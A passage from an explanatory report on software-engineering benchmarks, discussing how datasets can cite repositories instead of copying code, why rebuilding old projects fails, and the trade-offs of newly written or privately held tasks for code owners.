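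Another remedy is to publish pointers to repositories instead of their contents. GitHub's *Accelerating researchers and developers building multilingual AI with a new open dataset* describes a dataset of information about repositories that helps people find those with text in languages other than English. Help Net Security's *GitHub releases an open dataset for multilingual developer content* reports that the dataset has more than 80 million rows and is released under CC0, a Creative Commons tool for giving up copyright. GitHub can offer the rows so freely because they leave out the projects' own text and code.

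A benchmark could likewise list a repository, a commit and a file path, and let users fetch the code. If the owner deleted the project, new users could no longer get it from there. This would suit a collection of files like The Heap, but it works less well for tasks that run a program, because the tests and the human repair contain project code too, and rebuilding an old project from these details often fails. The complete images that Badertdinov and colleagues supply keep working when a repository changes, though the team warns that outside packages and online resources may still change or disappear.

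Some teams write new tasks instead of collecting old bug reports. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) has 100 tasks by expert programmers and keeps 76 of them private. It also describes DeepSWE, a benchmark with 113 original tasks set in 91 repositories. Writing new tasks avoids republishing someone's bug report and leaves no past repair for a model to memorise. But the makers still need permission to copy any existing project they use.

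Keeping tasks private protects them from use in training and limits how far the code spreads, but it also leaves the code's authors with less information. Scale AI hasn't published the tasks from its 12 held-out copyleft projects, so maintainers can't check them to see whether their project is included. The company could still tell an owner who asked whether their project is included, without revealing any of the tasks.
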